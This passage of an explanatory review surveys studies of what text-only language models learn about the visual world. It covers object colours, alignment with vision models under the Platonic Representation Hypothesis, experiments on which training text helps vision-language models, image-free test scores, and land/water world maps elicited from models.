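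As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, the correlation between its answers and people's ratings rose from about 0.52 to 0.66, while the correlation with the Google Books counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. Larger models therefore do more than copy the adjective that most often precedes a noun. They may still be recalling text, since the counts cover only adjacent words and would miss a sentence such as "the peel turns yellow as the banana ripens". Either way, models can learn the usual colours of most objects from text, and the limit that Paik and colleagues considered inherent was mostly due to the small size of the models.

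PaLM and GPT-3 are old models, and the 2026 studies by Loyola and colleagues and by Singh and Chopra tested relations between colours, not the colours of objects, so they don't show whether recent text-only models do better on CoDa. The dataset may also have little room left to show improvement. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors that the largest PaLM model made on single-colour objects and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others included yellow mangoes and grey kangaroos, which many people would accept.

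### Whether relations fix which colour is which

Alignment with CIELAB shows that a model's similarities between colours roughly match those people perceive. People blind from birth also know a good deal about these similarities, and image-trained models can reproduce them closely. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, trained on captioned images, came closest to people's judgements.

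The distances between colours are sometimes enough to identify each colour. In the example with red, orange and blue, all three CIELAB distances differ. Orange is the only colour in both the closest pair and the most distant pair, so someone with an unlabelled copy of Model A's distances could work out which point is orange, and then the other two. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) applies this idea to colour similarities from people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Software searched, without labels, for the matching between two sets of colours that best preserved the distances. GPT-4 also accepts images, so its results are weaker evidence about text-only models.

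This kind of matching needs accurate distances. In Model B, blue is the colour in both the closest and the most distant pair, so the same reasoning would label blue as orange and orange as blue. With correlations as low as the 0.24 that Abdou and colleagues found for BERT, such mistakes would be likely.

Matching a model's colour representations to human perception, even perfectly, requires a second set of colours to compare them with, and a text-only model has never seen any colours. Its training text connects colour words to things such as wavelengths, RGB codes and ripe tomatoes, but the model knows these only through text as well. Patel and Pavlick's experiment with rotated colour spaces shows how loosely the relations between colours are tied to particular colours. GPT-3 named colours almost as well when "red" had the wrong code as when it had the right one, because the examples in the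 prompt determined which name went with which code.

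## How closely text-only and vision models organise the same things

CIELAB is a standard for how colours look to people, but no such standard exists for dogs, beaches and buses. For these, researchers compare a text-only model with a vision model trained on photographs. A common choice is DINOv2, which is trained without captions to give similar lists of numbers to different versions of the same image. If the two models represent the same things as similar, the agreement must come from something the texts and photographs have in common. Researchers call this agreement representational alignment.

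### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Texts and images correspond to the shadows, and models trained on either should come to represent the same underlying reality.

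Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Few internal arrangements work well for many tasks at once, so there are fewer possible arrangements for general models. Larger models are more likely to come close to the best arrangement, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, a bias that Huh and colleagues expect to grow with model size.

They add a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. Some training methods give two items a similarity of about

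log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

plus a constant. This is the same comparison of actual with chance co-occurrence that produces maps from word statistics. Suppose that waves and gulls occur together four times as often as chance predicts. Their images and their descriptions then also occur together four times as often, so a vision model and a language model both learn a similarity of log 4, or about 1.39, without sharing any data.

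Real images and descriptions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that language may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that no image easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". In such cases they expect two models to align only as far as their data contain the same information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. This conceptual objection does not prevent researchers from testing whether text and vision models become more alike as they improve.

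### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

The usual test starts with n images and their captions. For each pair i, a researcher finds the k images that the vision model places closest to image i, and the k captions that the language model places closest to caption i. The score for that pair is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

s_i = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of s_i over all pairs. Here is an invented example with five pairs and two neighbours each.

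| Pair | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A dog on a beach | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. A dog on a sofa | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. An empty beach | 1, 5 | 1, 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4. An empty living room | 2, 5 | 2, 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5. A bus on a street | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.6. The language model put the two "empty" captions together, while the vision model put the bus with the other pictures without animals.

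Random lists would score 0.5 on average here, because each contains two of the four possible neighbours, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly above chance. The score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours in each list and n is the number of pairs. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, which gives a chance score of just under 0.01.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with text-only language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, using pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. More detailed captions also raised the alignment scores. CLIP's image encoder aligned best, but it is not independent of text because CLIP learned from captioned images.

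The highest score was 0.16, which means the models shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average. That is about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### How model size and dataset size affect the scores

Some measures of alignment rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. One is width, the number of values a model computes per item. Centred kernel alignment, the measure used above for colours, gives scores above zero even for random numbers when the models are wide and the items few. This spurious score grows with width divided by the number of items.

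The second cause is the depth of the models, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 comparisons, and the more comparisons there are, the higher the best score will be by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the images and repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of layers. They then set zero at the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded. On the original Wikipedia pairs, the correlation between centred kernel alignment and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

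The neighbour score falls sharply as the dataset grows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections. For DINOv2 and a text-only OpenLLaMA model, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among the original pairs to 0.008 among 15 million.

Their car example explains the drop. In a small collection, the car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because nothing else is close. In a large one, the nearest neighbour can reasonably differ, since it may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model.

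The score expected by chance falls even faster, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what random lists would give. But most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues examined in the larger collections were near-duplicate images that their filter had missed. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models remained strongly aligned in the same collections, so searching a larger collection does not by itself explain the sharp drop in alignment between vision and language models.

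The score stayed stable at every collection size when it was based on the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten. The original test used the nearest ten of 1,024 items, or about 1 per cent, so it measured agreement about broad categories. Among a million pairs, the advantage of stronger language models also disappeared with ten neighbours but returned with the nearest 1 per cent. Gröger and colleagues used the same small set, so this narrows their conclusion too.

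### Newer models and better captions

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that alignment with vision models will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original Wikipedia pairs with 55 language models, including recent ones. They fitted a line to the older models and used it to predict the newer models' alignment from four tests of reasoning and knowledge. R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, so the older trend did not carry over, and alignment with the vision model DINOv2 had levelled off. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction (R² of 0.49) or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense (R² of 0.30).

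Some recent language models have also learned from images. That should raise their alignment with vision models if it has any effect, so it is unlikely to explain the levelling off.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue that the Wikipedia captions are the problem. They compared 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the models' alignment with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They treated all 21 as text-only models.

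| Captions | Correlation with MMLU score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The correlation was almost as strong when a language model cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length. Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions need to be clean and describe what is visible, and that length alone does not explain the trend. On DOCCI, alignment also correlated with scores on a science test (0.73), but not significantly with scores on arithmetic problems, which depend less on knowledge of visible things.

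This is good evidence against the claim that the trend has ended, but it does not address the objection about dataset size, because Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs.

They also provide reference points for the absolute scores. With informative captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored just above 0.3 when paired with text models adapted to produce embeddings, while two models of the same modality scored about 0.5. CLIP scored below 0.3, although its developers trained its text and image parts together. Its training rewards matching an image to its own caption, which does not require the other images and captions to be in the same order of closeness. A low neighbour score therefore does not mean a system is bad at matching images to text.

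*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) tested what the alignment depends on by changing the inputs. It used 1,000 captioned photographs and measured how well a linear formula predicts a language model's activations from a vision model's, and the reverse. Turning the photographs grey did not reduce alignment, but removing the foreground objects did. Scrambling the captions' words reduced alignment more than keeping only the nouns and verbs, though only when the formula predicted language from vision. This suggests that the models share more than a list of the objects present.

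Extra captions can raise or lower an alignment score, depending on how researchers use them. When He and colleagues averaged the activations for several captions of one photograph, alignment improved up to about ten captions, because averaging removes quirks of wording. The neighbour score fell when Koepke and colleagues added captions as separate items, because captions for one photograph displaced other photographs' captions from the neighbour list. They accept that this effect is partly a flaw in the measure.

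### Whether the mismatch comes from the data

Short captions seem to explain only part of the gap between language and vision models. Koepke and colleagues compared twelve language models with the vision model DINOv2 on photographs in 1,000 categories, using captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. Alignment rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

At that point, centred kernel alignment between text-only and vision models was 83 to 92 per cent of the level that two vision models reach. The correlation between full lists of distances, which Abdou and colleagues used in their colour study, was only 51 to 58 per cent of the level for two vision models. Agreement was highest when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest patterns in each model, and fell as they added finer detail. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories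 but organise the details differently.

The models may share more detail within categories than the phrase "coarse structure" suggests. Their agreement on distances within a category was 77 to 85 per cent of the vision-only level, about the same as their agreement on distances between category averages.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the gap between text and vision models will persist at any scale because images and texts contain different information. For one pair of photographs, both with captions about a small bird on a branch, a text model represented the captions almost identically (similarity 0.97), but DINOv3 represented the photographs as unrelated (−0.06). Across the COCO collection of captioned photographs, image similarities typically differed from the corresponding caption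 similarities by 3.3 times as much as two text models differed from each other. Two vision models differed by 1.3 times that text-model baseline, and even CLIP's own image and text encoders differed by 2.9 times the baseline.

They also show that a linear map from one set of concept vectors to another exists exactly when every weighted sum that is zero in the first set is also zero in the second. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first, it must in the second. They tested this with 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, and vision models less than 45 per cent.

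The argument is strong against complete convergence. A caption that says "green" does not specify the shade, so no model, however good, can recover it from the caption. The analogy test is less fair to vision models, because the analogies were collected for text and countries are hard to photograph. The theorem concerns exact equations, while the analogies hold only approximately in any model, so a useful approximate map could still exist. Gideoni and colleagues expect weaker versions of the hypothesis to hold.

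### Mapping images to words

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) looked for an approximate map between the two kinds of model by fitting one and testing it on new concepts. They used fourteen text-only models from the BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 families and fourteen vision models. For each concept, they averaged the vision model's numbers over many photographs and the language model's activations for the word over Wikipedia sentences. They then used 70 per cent of the concepts to find the best rotation between the two spaces. A rotation preserves distances, so it works only if the distances in the two spaces already match.

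For each remaining concept, they rotated the visual average into the language space and found the nearest of 79,059 words and phrases. For the best pairs of models, a correct name was among the nearest 100 about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 0.15 per cent for random choices and 0.6 per cent for a baseline that used only word length and frequency. Larger language models did better.

The nearest 100 is a generous criterion. For photographs of a royal palm, the list included "royal palm" and "coconut palm", but also "palazzo" and "palatial", which resemble the answer mainly in spelling. When only the nearest ten counted, the success rate fell to about one in five at most.

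Success also depended on how varied a concept's photographs and contexts were, how common its word was, and whether the word had several meanings. An average for "crane", for instance, mixes the bird with the machine, so it is unlikely to match photographs of either.

Human habits and categories could account for some of the similarity between text-only and vision models, although Li and colleagues argue that any similarity must come from the world because the two kinds learn from independent data. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and two of the three vision families also learned from category labels that people had assigned.

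Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a rotation can also match how activations affect output in one model to how they affect it in another. In 23 language models, mostly text-only, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce a given word. They did the same for each category in 19 image classifiers that had never received text. They then fitted a rotation on almost 600 category names and tested it on 120 others.

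Adding a language model's rotated direction to a classifier's activations raised the odds of the matching category about twentyfold relative to the other categories. Rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect. The method worked for all 437 pairs of models, both from language model to classifier and from classifier to language model. On a logarithmic scale, however, the rotated direction had only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own direction for the category, and the figure was 20 per cent from classifier to language model. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, so much of what the rotation carried over was again the broad category.

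The classifiers trained on no text, but people had defined the 1,000 categories they learned. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without categories, showed no such agreement in this test, so this kind of alignment may require human categories.

Murphy and Brostow also compared language models with GloVe, the static embedding, by applying rotated directions from each to Qwen3-VL, which had learned from both images and text. Directions from four language models, three of them text-only, made Qwen3-VL report a different object in a photograph in 87 per cent of tests. The rate was 74 per cent when they limited the rotation to 300 dimensions, the same number as GloVe, and 51 per cent for GloVe itself. As with geography, word association accounts for a large part of the result, and language models add to it.

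### A theorem on when models must converge

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that one family of models, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), must converge under certain conditions. A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs that belong together. Training brings the numbers that represent the two inputs closer, while a second term in the training objective stops all inputs from getting the same numbers.

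The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and has three conditions:

- Different states produce different images and different texts.
- The training pairs link the same states equally often in both modalities.
- The best solution to the training problem is unique except for rotation.

If all three conditions hold and training finds that solution, the image model and the text model provably learn the same arrangement up to a rotation, because both solve the same problem about the states of the world, written in different coordinates.

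The lake with four towns illustrates the third condition, because its north–south and east–west patterns were equally strong and the next strongest pattern was weaker. A model with room for two patterns keeps both, so any two such models differ only by a rotation. A model with room for only one could keep either, so one model could record north–south positions and another east–west positions, and no rotation turns one into the other.

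Ordinary language models and DINOv2 do not meet these conditions, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for the models in the studies above. Next-token prediction in effect pairs a passage with its own continuation, which shares its author and style as well as its subject. DINOv2 pairs crops of one photograph, which share lighting and viewpoint.

Pairing two descriptions of the same scene may be a better training method. Balestriero and LeCun trained three text models of 109 million parameters on the same texts describing 940 million web images, and measured their alignment with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia pairs.

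| Text model | Mutual nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|
| JEPA, two texts about one image | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 0.111 |
| JEPA, two altered copies of one text | 0.088 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |

The small model beat language models more than 600 times its size, but it had information that ordinary text lacks about which texts described the same image. An image captioner also wrote two of the three texts for each image. In a smaller comparison, replacing these captions with paraphrases of the original web text lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The small model's result shows that the training objective matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from human writing alone.

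### Matching without paired examples

All the maps above needed some images with known names, but matching by distances alone, as with red, orange and blue, can work without named images if the two arrangements are similar enough.

Balestriero and LeCun tested this with a method that Schnaus and colleagues had published the same month. It matches clusters of images to clusters of captions and then refines a rotation. The images came from one half of a COCO collection and the captions from the other half, so no image had its own caption in the data. With DINOv2 and the text-only language model Qwen3-8B, on average 1.8 per cent of the wrong candidates in a separate test set were closer than the true match, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

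The same rotation let the pair of models classify new photographs. They picked the correct category out of ten for 83.4 per cent of images. With 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their top five choices included the correct one 47.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

The method did not work everywhere. On Flickr photographs, using about 15,000 images and the captions of 15,000 other images, none of the widely used text models that Balestriero and LeCun tried ranked the right caption first for more than 0.3 per cent of images. Their own JEPA averaged 16.4 per cent, with large differences between runs. The COCO test was also easier than matching unrelated photographs and texts would be, because its images and captions came from one collection and covered the same mix of subjects.

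A few known pairs make the task much more reliable. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a method that uses 500 pairs and about 29,000 unpaired items from COCO. The method put a correct match among the first ten results for 79.3 per cent of COCO queries. Without further fitting, it did so for 59.7 per cent of Flickr queries.

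## Training experiments: which text gives a model knowledge about the visual world

Alignment studies compare finished models, whose training texts differ in too many ways to show which kind of text matters. In a training experiment, researchers choose the texts and train a separate language model on each. They attach to each model the same vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, and give every combination the same further training on captioned images and visual questions. If one combination does better on visual tests, the text is the likely cause, because everything after the text training was identical.

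Each language model is text-only until the researchers attach the encoder. The finished system has learned from images, so its score shows how much the text helped the model learn to use images, rather than what the model knew beforehand.

### One linear map from images to text

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues (2022) trained only a linear map from a vision encoder to GPT-J, a text-only model, and left both models unchanged. The map converts the encoder's output into a form GPT-J can take in place of tokens. With this map, GPT-J could caption images and answer questions about them.

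The experiments compared encoders trained with different amounts of language. For the visual questions in the table, the prompt contained four worked examples.

| Encoder | Language in its training | Visual questions (%) | Animals named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image given | – | 37.0 | – |
| BEIT | None | 31.7 | 13 |
| NFRN50 | Category labels | 39.2 | 43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 40.3 | 59 |

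The results on visual questions are weak evidence that GPT-J used the images. It scored 37.0 per cent without images, only 3.3 points more with the CLIP encoder, and less with BEIT. Naming animals is a better test because the image is the only clue. GPT-J named them far better with the encoders trained with language, although coarse visual properties transferred about equally well from all three encoders. Training an encoder with language therefore seems to help mainly with naming what an image shows.

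### Sixteen models trained on sixteen kinds of text

GPT-J's training text was fixed, so this experiment could not show which parts of it helped. Han and colleagues varied the text in more than 100 experiments, with models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters. In most of them, a model of 3 billion parameters learned from 30 billion tokens. They then trained a small connecting network on a million captioned images and tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of which included images. They tested the results on sixteen public benchmarks in four groups:

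- General: recognising what a picture shows, with some common sense.
- Knowledge: science and mathematics questions about diagrams and figures.
- OCR and Chart: reading text and charts in images.
- Vision-Centric: counting, depth, spatial relations and visual puzzles.

More parameters and more web text generally raised the scores. On Vision-Centric questions, extra text soon stopped helping small models but kept helping the largest. Scores for reading text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of text.

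The central comparison used sixteen models, each trained on a single source of text. The models that did best on Vision-Centric questions all scored above 42 per cent, and had learned either from reasoning-heavy text (code, mathematics and academic writing) or from text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. Training on web pages gave the best results on the General and OCR groups of questions.

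To find out what each source contained, Han and colleagues had a language model label passages of 1,024 tokens. A passage could count as both reasoning and visual description.

| Source | Reasoning (%) | Visual description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 97.3 | 3.7 |
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 8.0 |
| Academic writing | 83.3 | 5.3 |
| Web pages | 10.0 | 26.9 |
| Literature | 9.1 | 33.5 |
| Encyclopedias | 3.4 | 12.4 |

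Training on code produced one of the best models for Vision-Centric questions, even though code contains very little visual description. The labels may miss some relevant content, since a program that positions shapes on a screen could be labeled only as code. Even so, descriptions of how things look can't easily explain the result.

### How much of each kind of text helps

Han and colleagues next mixed the labelled passages in different proportions, always using 30 billion tokens in total. Scores kept rising until reasoning text made up 75 per cent of the mixture. A small amount of visual description also helped, but the benefit soon levelled off.

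In a finer search over 30 mixtures, the one with 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual text had the highest average score, 32.7 per cent. With reasoning fixed at 60 per cent, raising the visual share from 5 to 15 per cent improved the average from 31.9 to 32.7, and raising it further to 30 per cent lowered it to 31.6. The same rise and fall appeared with 65 per cent reasoning, so the pattern is probably real. The exact optimum is much less certain, because all 30 averages lie between 30.7 and 32.7 and every run used the same random seed, so we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance.

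They then trained two models of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One used a mixture chosen for language tasks, with 33 per cent reasoning and 22 per cent visual text. The other used a balanced mixture, with 52 per cent reasoning and 15 per cent visual text.

| Test group | Language mixture (%) | Balanced mixture (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.9 | 49.6 | 2.7 |
| Knowledge | 28.4 | 29.0 | 0.7 |
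| OCR and Chart | 21.5 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Vision-Centric | 46.3 | 46.6 | 0.3 |
| Overall | 37.3 | 38.6 | 1.3 |

The balanced mixture did better in every group, but nearly all the improvement was in General and OCR, which Han and colleagues treat as tests of perception. They treat the other two groups as tests of reasoning, so the gains fit poorly with the idea that reasoning text mainly improves visual reasoning. The mixtures also differed in other ways, such as their share of literature, which was 20 per cent in one and 2 per cent in the other.

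### Perception and reasoning

Several smaller results support treating the two abilities as separate. Across 105 models, General scores correlated with OCR scores (0.37), and Knowledge scores with Vision-Centric scores (0.33). Correlations between scores from different pairs were very weak or slightly negative. Han and colleagues also repeated the reasoning-text experiment with three vision encoders. More reasoning text improved the reasoning scores in nearly the same way with all three, but the perception scores changed differently with each encoder.

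They also removed parts of the tuning data. Removing the examples that trained perception lowered the General and OCR scores most, whereas removing those that trained reasoning lowered no score by much. They conclude that perception depends more on the encoder and later tuning, and that visual reasoning comes mostly from text. But there were 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, so part of the difference may reflect how much data they removed.

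Han and colleagues asked the models for explanations. As code went from none of the training text to all of it, the share of explanations that another language model judged coherent rose from 4.5 to 9.5 per cent, and the explanations became more than six times longer. Han and colleagues see this as strong support for reasoning that transfers from text to images. The change is in the direction they predicted, but more than 90 per cent of the explanations were still not judged coherent, and they acknowledge that the extra length may be a style learned from code.

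*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also links text ability to visual performance. Li and colleagues attached the same type of vision encoder to 34 existing language models from seven families and trained more than 150 systems with one recipe. A score calculated from over 200 text benchmarks predicted average visual accuracy with a typical error of 1.3 percentage points. Structured reasoning and scientific knowledge were associated with better visual performance. Higher scores on some other text benchmarks were associated with worse visual performance, which Li and colleagues suspect reflects training aimed at those benchmarks. They did not control the language models' training data, so the study cannot confirm which kinds of text improve visual performance.

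### Answering without the image

A model can answer some visual questions without seeing the image. In a blind test, researchers withhold the image and count how many questions the model still gets right. Suppose each question has four options, and a model scores 45 per cent without images and 60 per cent with them. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the images add 15 points, and another 20 come from something other than guessing or the images.

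Knowledge from text may let a model answer a question about an image without seeing it. For example, a model that has learned from text that bananas are usually yellow can often give the colour of a banana in a photograph. The wording of the question may also give the answer away, or the model may have learned which options tend to be right in tests of that kind. A blind score, which is measured without the images, shows how far these three factors together raise a model above random guessing, but not how much each contributes.

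Han and colleagues tuned their 7-billion-parameter models on visual questions without the images before the normal tuning with images. This blind stage raised overall scores by about 0.9 points and knowledge scores by about 2 points, but lowered OCR scores by 0.7 to 1.0 points. This pattern makes sense if the blind stage teaches a model to rely on what it already knows and on patterns in the questions, since neither helps it read a sign in a photograph.

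Han and colleagues also asked a range of chatbots two questions without supplying the image. Many chose an option anyway, and one described an urban street. Others replied that there was no image. This tests whether a model reports that the image is missing, and two questions are too few to measure knowledge. The researchers did not give image-free scores for the sixteen single-source models, which would have shown how much of each model's result came from text alone.

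Such scores matter because blind accuracy can be high. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7 per cent on AI2D and 51.2 per cent on MMMU from the question text alone. Han and colleagues include both benchmarks in their Knowledge group, on which their own models averaged less than 30 per cent even with the images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49 to 60 per cent without images and 57 to 94 per cent with them.

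*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. These models had also learned from images, so the result does not measure what they learned from text. Accuracy fell when researchers told the models that there was no image and asked them to guess, so a score without images also depends on the wording of the prompt.

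In their most useful experiment for text-only models, they tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image-trained models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The model had learned regularities in the questions and answers, since it could not have known what a particular patient's X-ray showed. A high score without images after tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model knows how things look.

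Better-designed questions can remove much of this problem. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), accuracy on the basic questions fell by 34 to 61 percentage points without the image. But to measure knowledge from text, researchers need questions that can be answered without an image but not from patterns in the test. For example, they could test an untuned text-only model on a version of CoDa, which asks about objects' usual colours, with each colour as the right answer equally often. A model that merely favoured common answers would then do no better than chance.

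### General skills or knowledge of appearances

Training on text could also improve a model's performance on visual tasks without teaching it anything about how things look. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision model to fill in missing symbols in strings of nested brackets before its normal training on photographs. The strings contained no words or images. This warm-up took 1 per cent of the training budget and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5 to 79.2 per cent. A similar warm-up on computer-generated fractal images raised it only to 78.1 per cent.

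Shinnick and colleagues conclude that models learn general skills from the brackets, such as keeping track of nested and distant relations. Code and mathematics contain many such relations, which may be why they help models answer visual questions. One of the text benchmarks that Li and colleagues found to be associated with good visual performance is based on nested brackets, which offers some support for this explanation.

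Even meaningless text can help a model generate images. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), models learned from text and images together, and text made only of repeated single letters improved image generation more than real web pages did. The researchers attribute this to web pages being harder to learn and competing with images for the model's capacity. A gain from adding text therefore need not come from anything the text describes, and the smaller gain from web pages does not show that they lack visual information.

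To test whether text teaches a model what things look like, researchers could remove every description of flamingos from the training text and check whether the tuned system gets worse at flamingos in particular. Han and colleagues varied broad categories of text but did not remove single concepts. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* did remove single concepts, but from one of two image tasks rather than from text. Models trained on a colour only in the image-generation task could not answer questions about it, but they then learned to do so faster than models that had never been trained on that colour. Knowledge from text might likewise be missed by a direct test and show up only as faster learning.

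### What training on images adds

The same study also tested the benefit of text at a larger scale, with 50 billion tokens of visual data in every run and up to 200 billion tokens of text. Adding text improved all four groups of visual scores, especially Knowledge and OCR, but the runs with more text also had more training in total. The result supports the earlier finding that text helps, but it is not an independent replication, because Junlin Han led the 2025 study and is also the contact for this one.

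Images add to what a model learns from text. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), models first trained on both text and images answered visual questions better after tuning than models first trained on text alone. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports a similar advantage on spatial questions that contain no images. All its models learned from 250 billion tokens of text, and some also learned from up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. The models with the most multimodal data beat the text-only ones, and the gap widened as the models grew to 3 billion parameters.

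Average scores on sixteen other text benchmarks hardly changed, so a general benefit from more training is unlikely to explain the multimodal models' advantage. The text-only models had evidently not learned everything about space that helps in answering written questions. But multimodal data usually include captions, which often describe where things are. Training another set of models on the same captions without the images would show how much of the advantage came from the images.

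## Asking models about places: accuracy and regional bias

Researchers can test almost any model by asking it where things are. They don't need access to its activations, as they do for probes, or control over its training text, as they do for training experiments.

### A world map from one-word answers

In August 2025, a blogger published world maps made by asking language models whether points on a grid were land or water. Each prompt gave one point's latitude and longitude and told the model to answer only "Land" or "Water". The points were usually two degrees apart, which requires 16,200 prompts per map.

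Each point on the maps shows the probability that the model answers "Land" rather than "Water", ignoring all other tokens. If a model gives "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, the point gets a value of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Some companies do not release these probabilities, so for their models the blogger usually asked each question four times and used the share of "Land" answers, which gives a coarser map.

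Alibaba's text-only Qwen 2.5 models drew better maps as they got larger. The smallest, with 500 million parameters, put land everywhere. A model three times larger put more land in the north-east quadrant than in the south-west. At 7 billion parameters, rough versions of America and Oceania were separate from Eurasia, and in larger models Africa and South America became recognisable. Llama 3.1 405B, also text-only, drew one of the best maps.

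DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GPT-3.5 are also text-only, while the Llama 4, Grok, Claude and Gemini models and GPT-4.1 were also trained on images. GPT-4.1's map was extremely good, but the blogger found it about as sharp as Llama 3.1 405B's, so training on images isn't needed to explain its quality. These comparisons are by eye because the blogger chose not to score the maps.

### Compression or familiar numbers

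The smaller models produced large, smooth blobs of land, as if they had learned a few broad rules, such as "most of the north-east is land". A model that had memorised individual places would produce specks of land around well-documented cities and guesses elsewhere. The blogger takes the blobs as a sign of compression and of some internal notion of distance. They resemble the slow waves in Karkada and colleagues' theory, although that theory concerns words and this test uses numerals.

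One reader objected that the models could be looking up the answers, since training text contains many coordinates in Wikipedia articles and public tables. Simple look-up does not explain the blobs, but another version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Published coordinates are mostly for towns, mountains and other things on land. A model could therefore produce a passable map by answering "Land" whenever a pair of numbers resembles pairs common in its training text, without having learned what is at any of the points. The numerals affect at least some answers. One Qwen map has a cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number, which corresponds to nothing on Earth.

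A researcher could test this explanation by comparing well-documented points at sea, such as famous shipwrecks, with remote points in the Sahara or Siberia. A model that relies on familiarity should often get both wrong.

Coordinates also make it easy to fill gaps, because a point between two nearby points on land is usually on land too. The what3words system removes this advantage by giving every small square on Earth three arbitrary words, so neighbouring squares have unrelated names. When another reader gave GPT-5 a what3words address in Westminster, London, the model concluded that the place was probably at sea.

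The maps can also understate what a model knows. Many people who can sketch the continents from memory could not say what lies at 15° north, 12° east. Later training also affects the maps. A version of Qwen 2.5 tuned for programming produced a much worse map than the general version built on the same base model.

### Coordinates, distances and outlines

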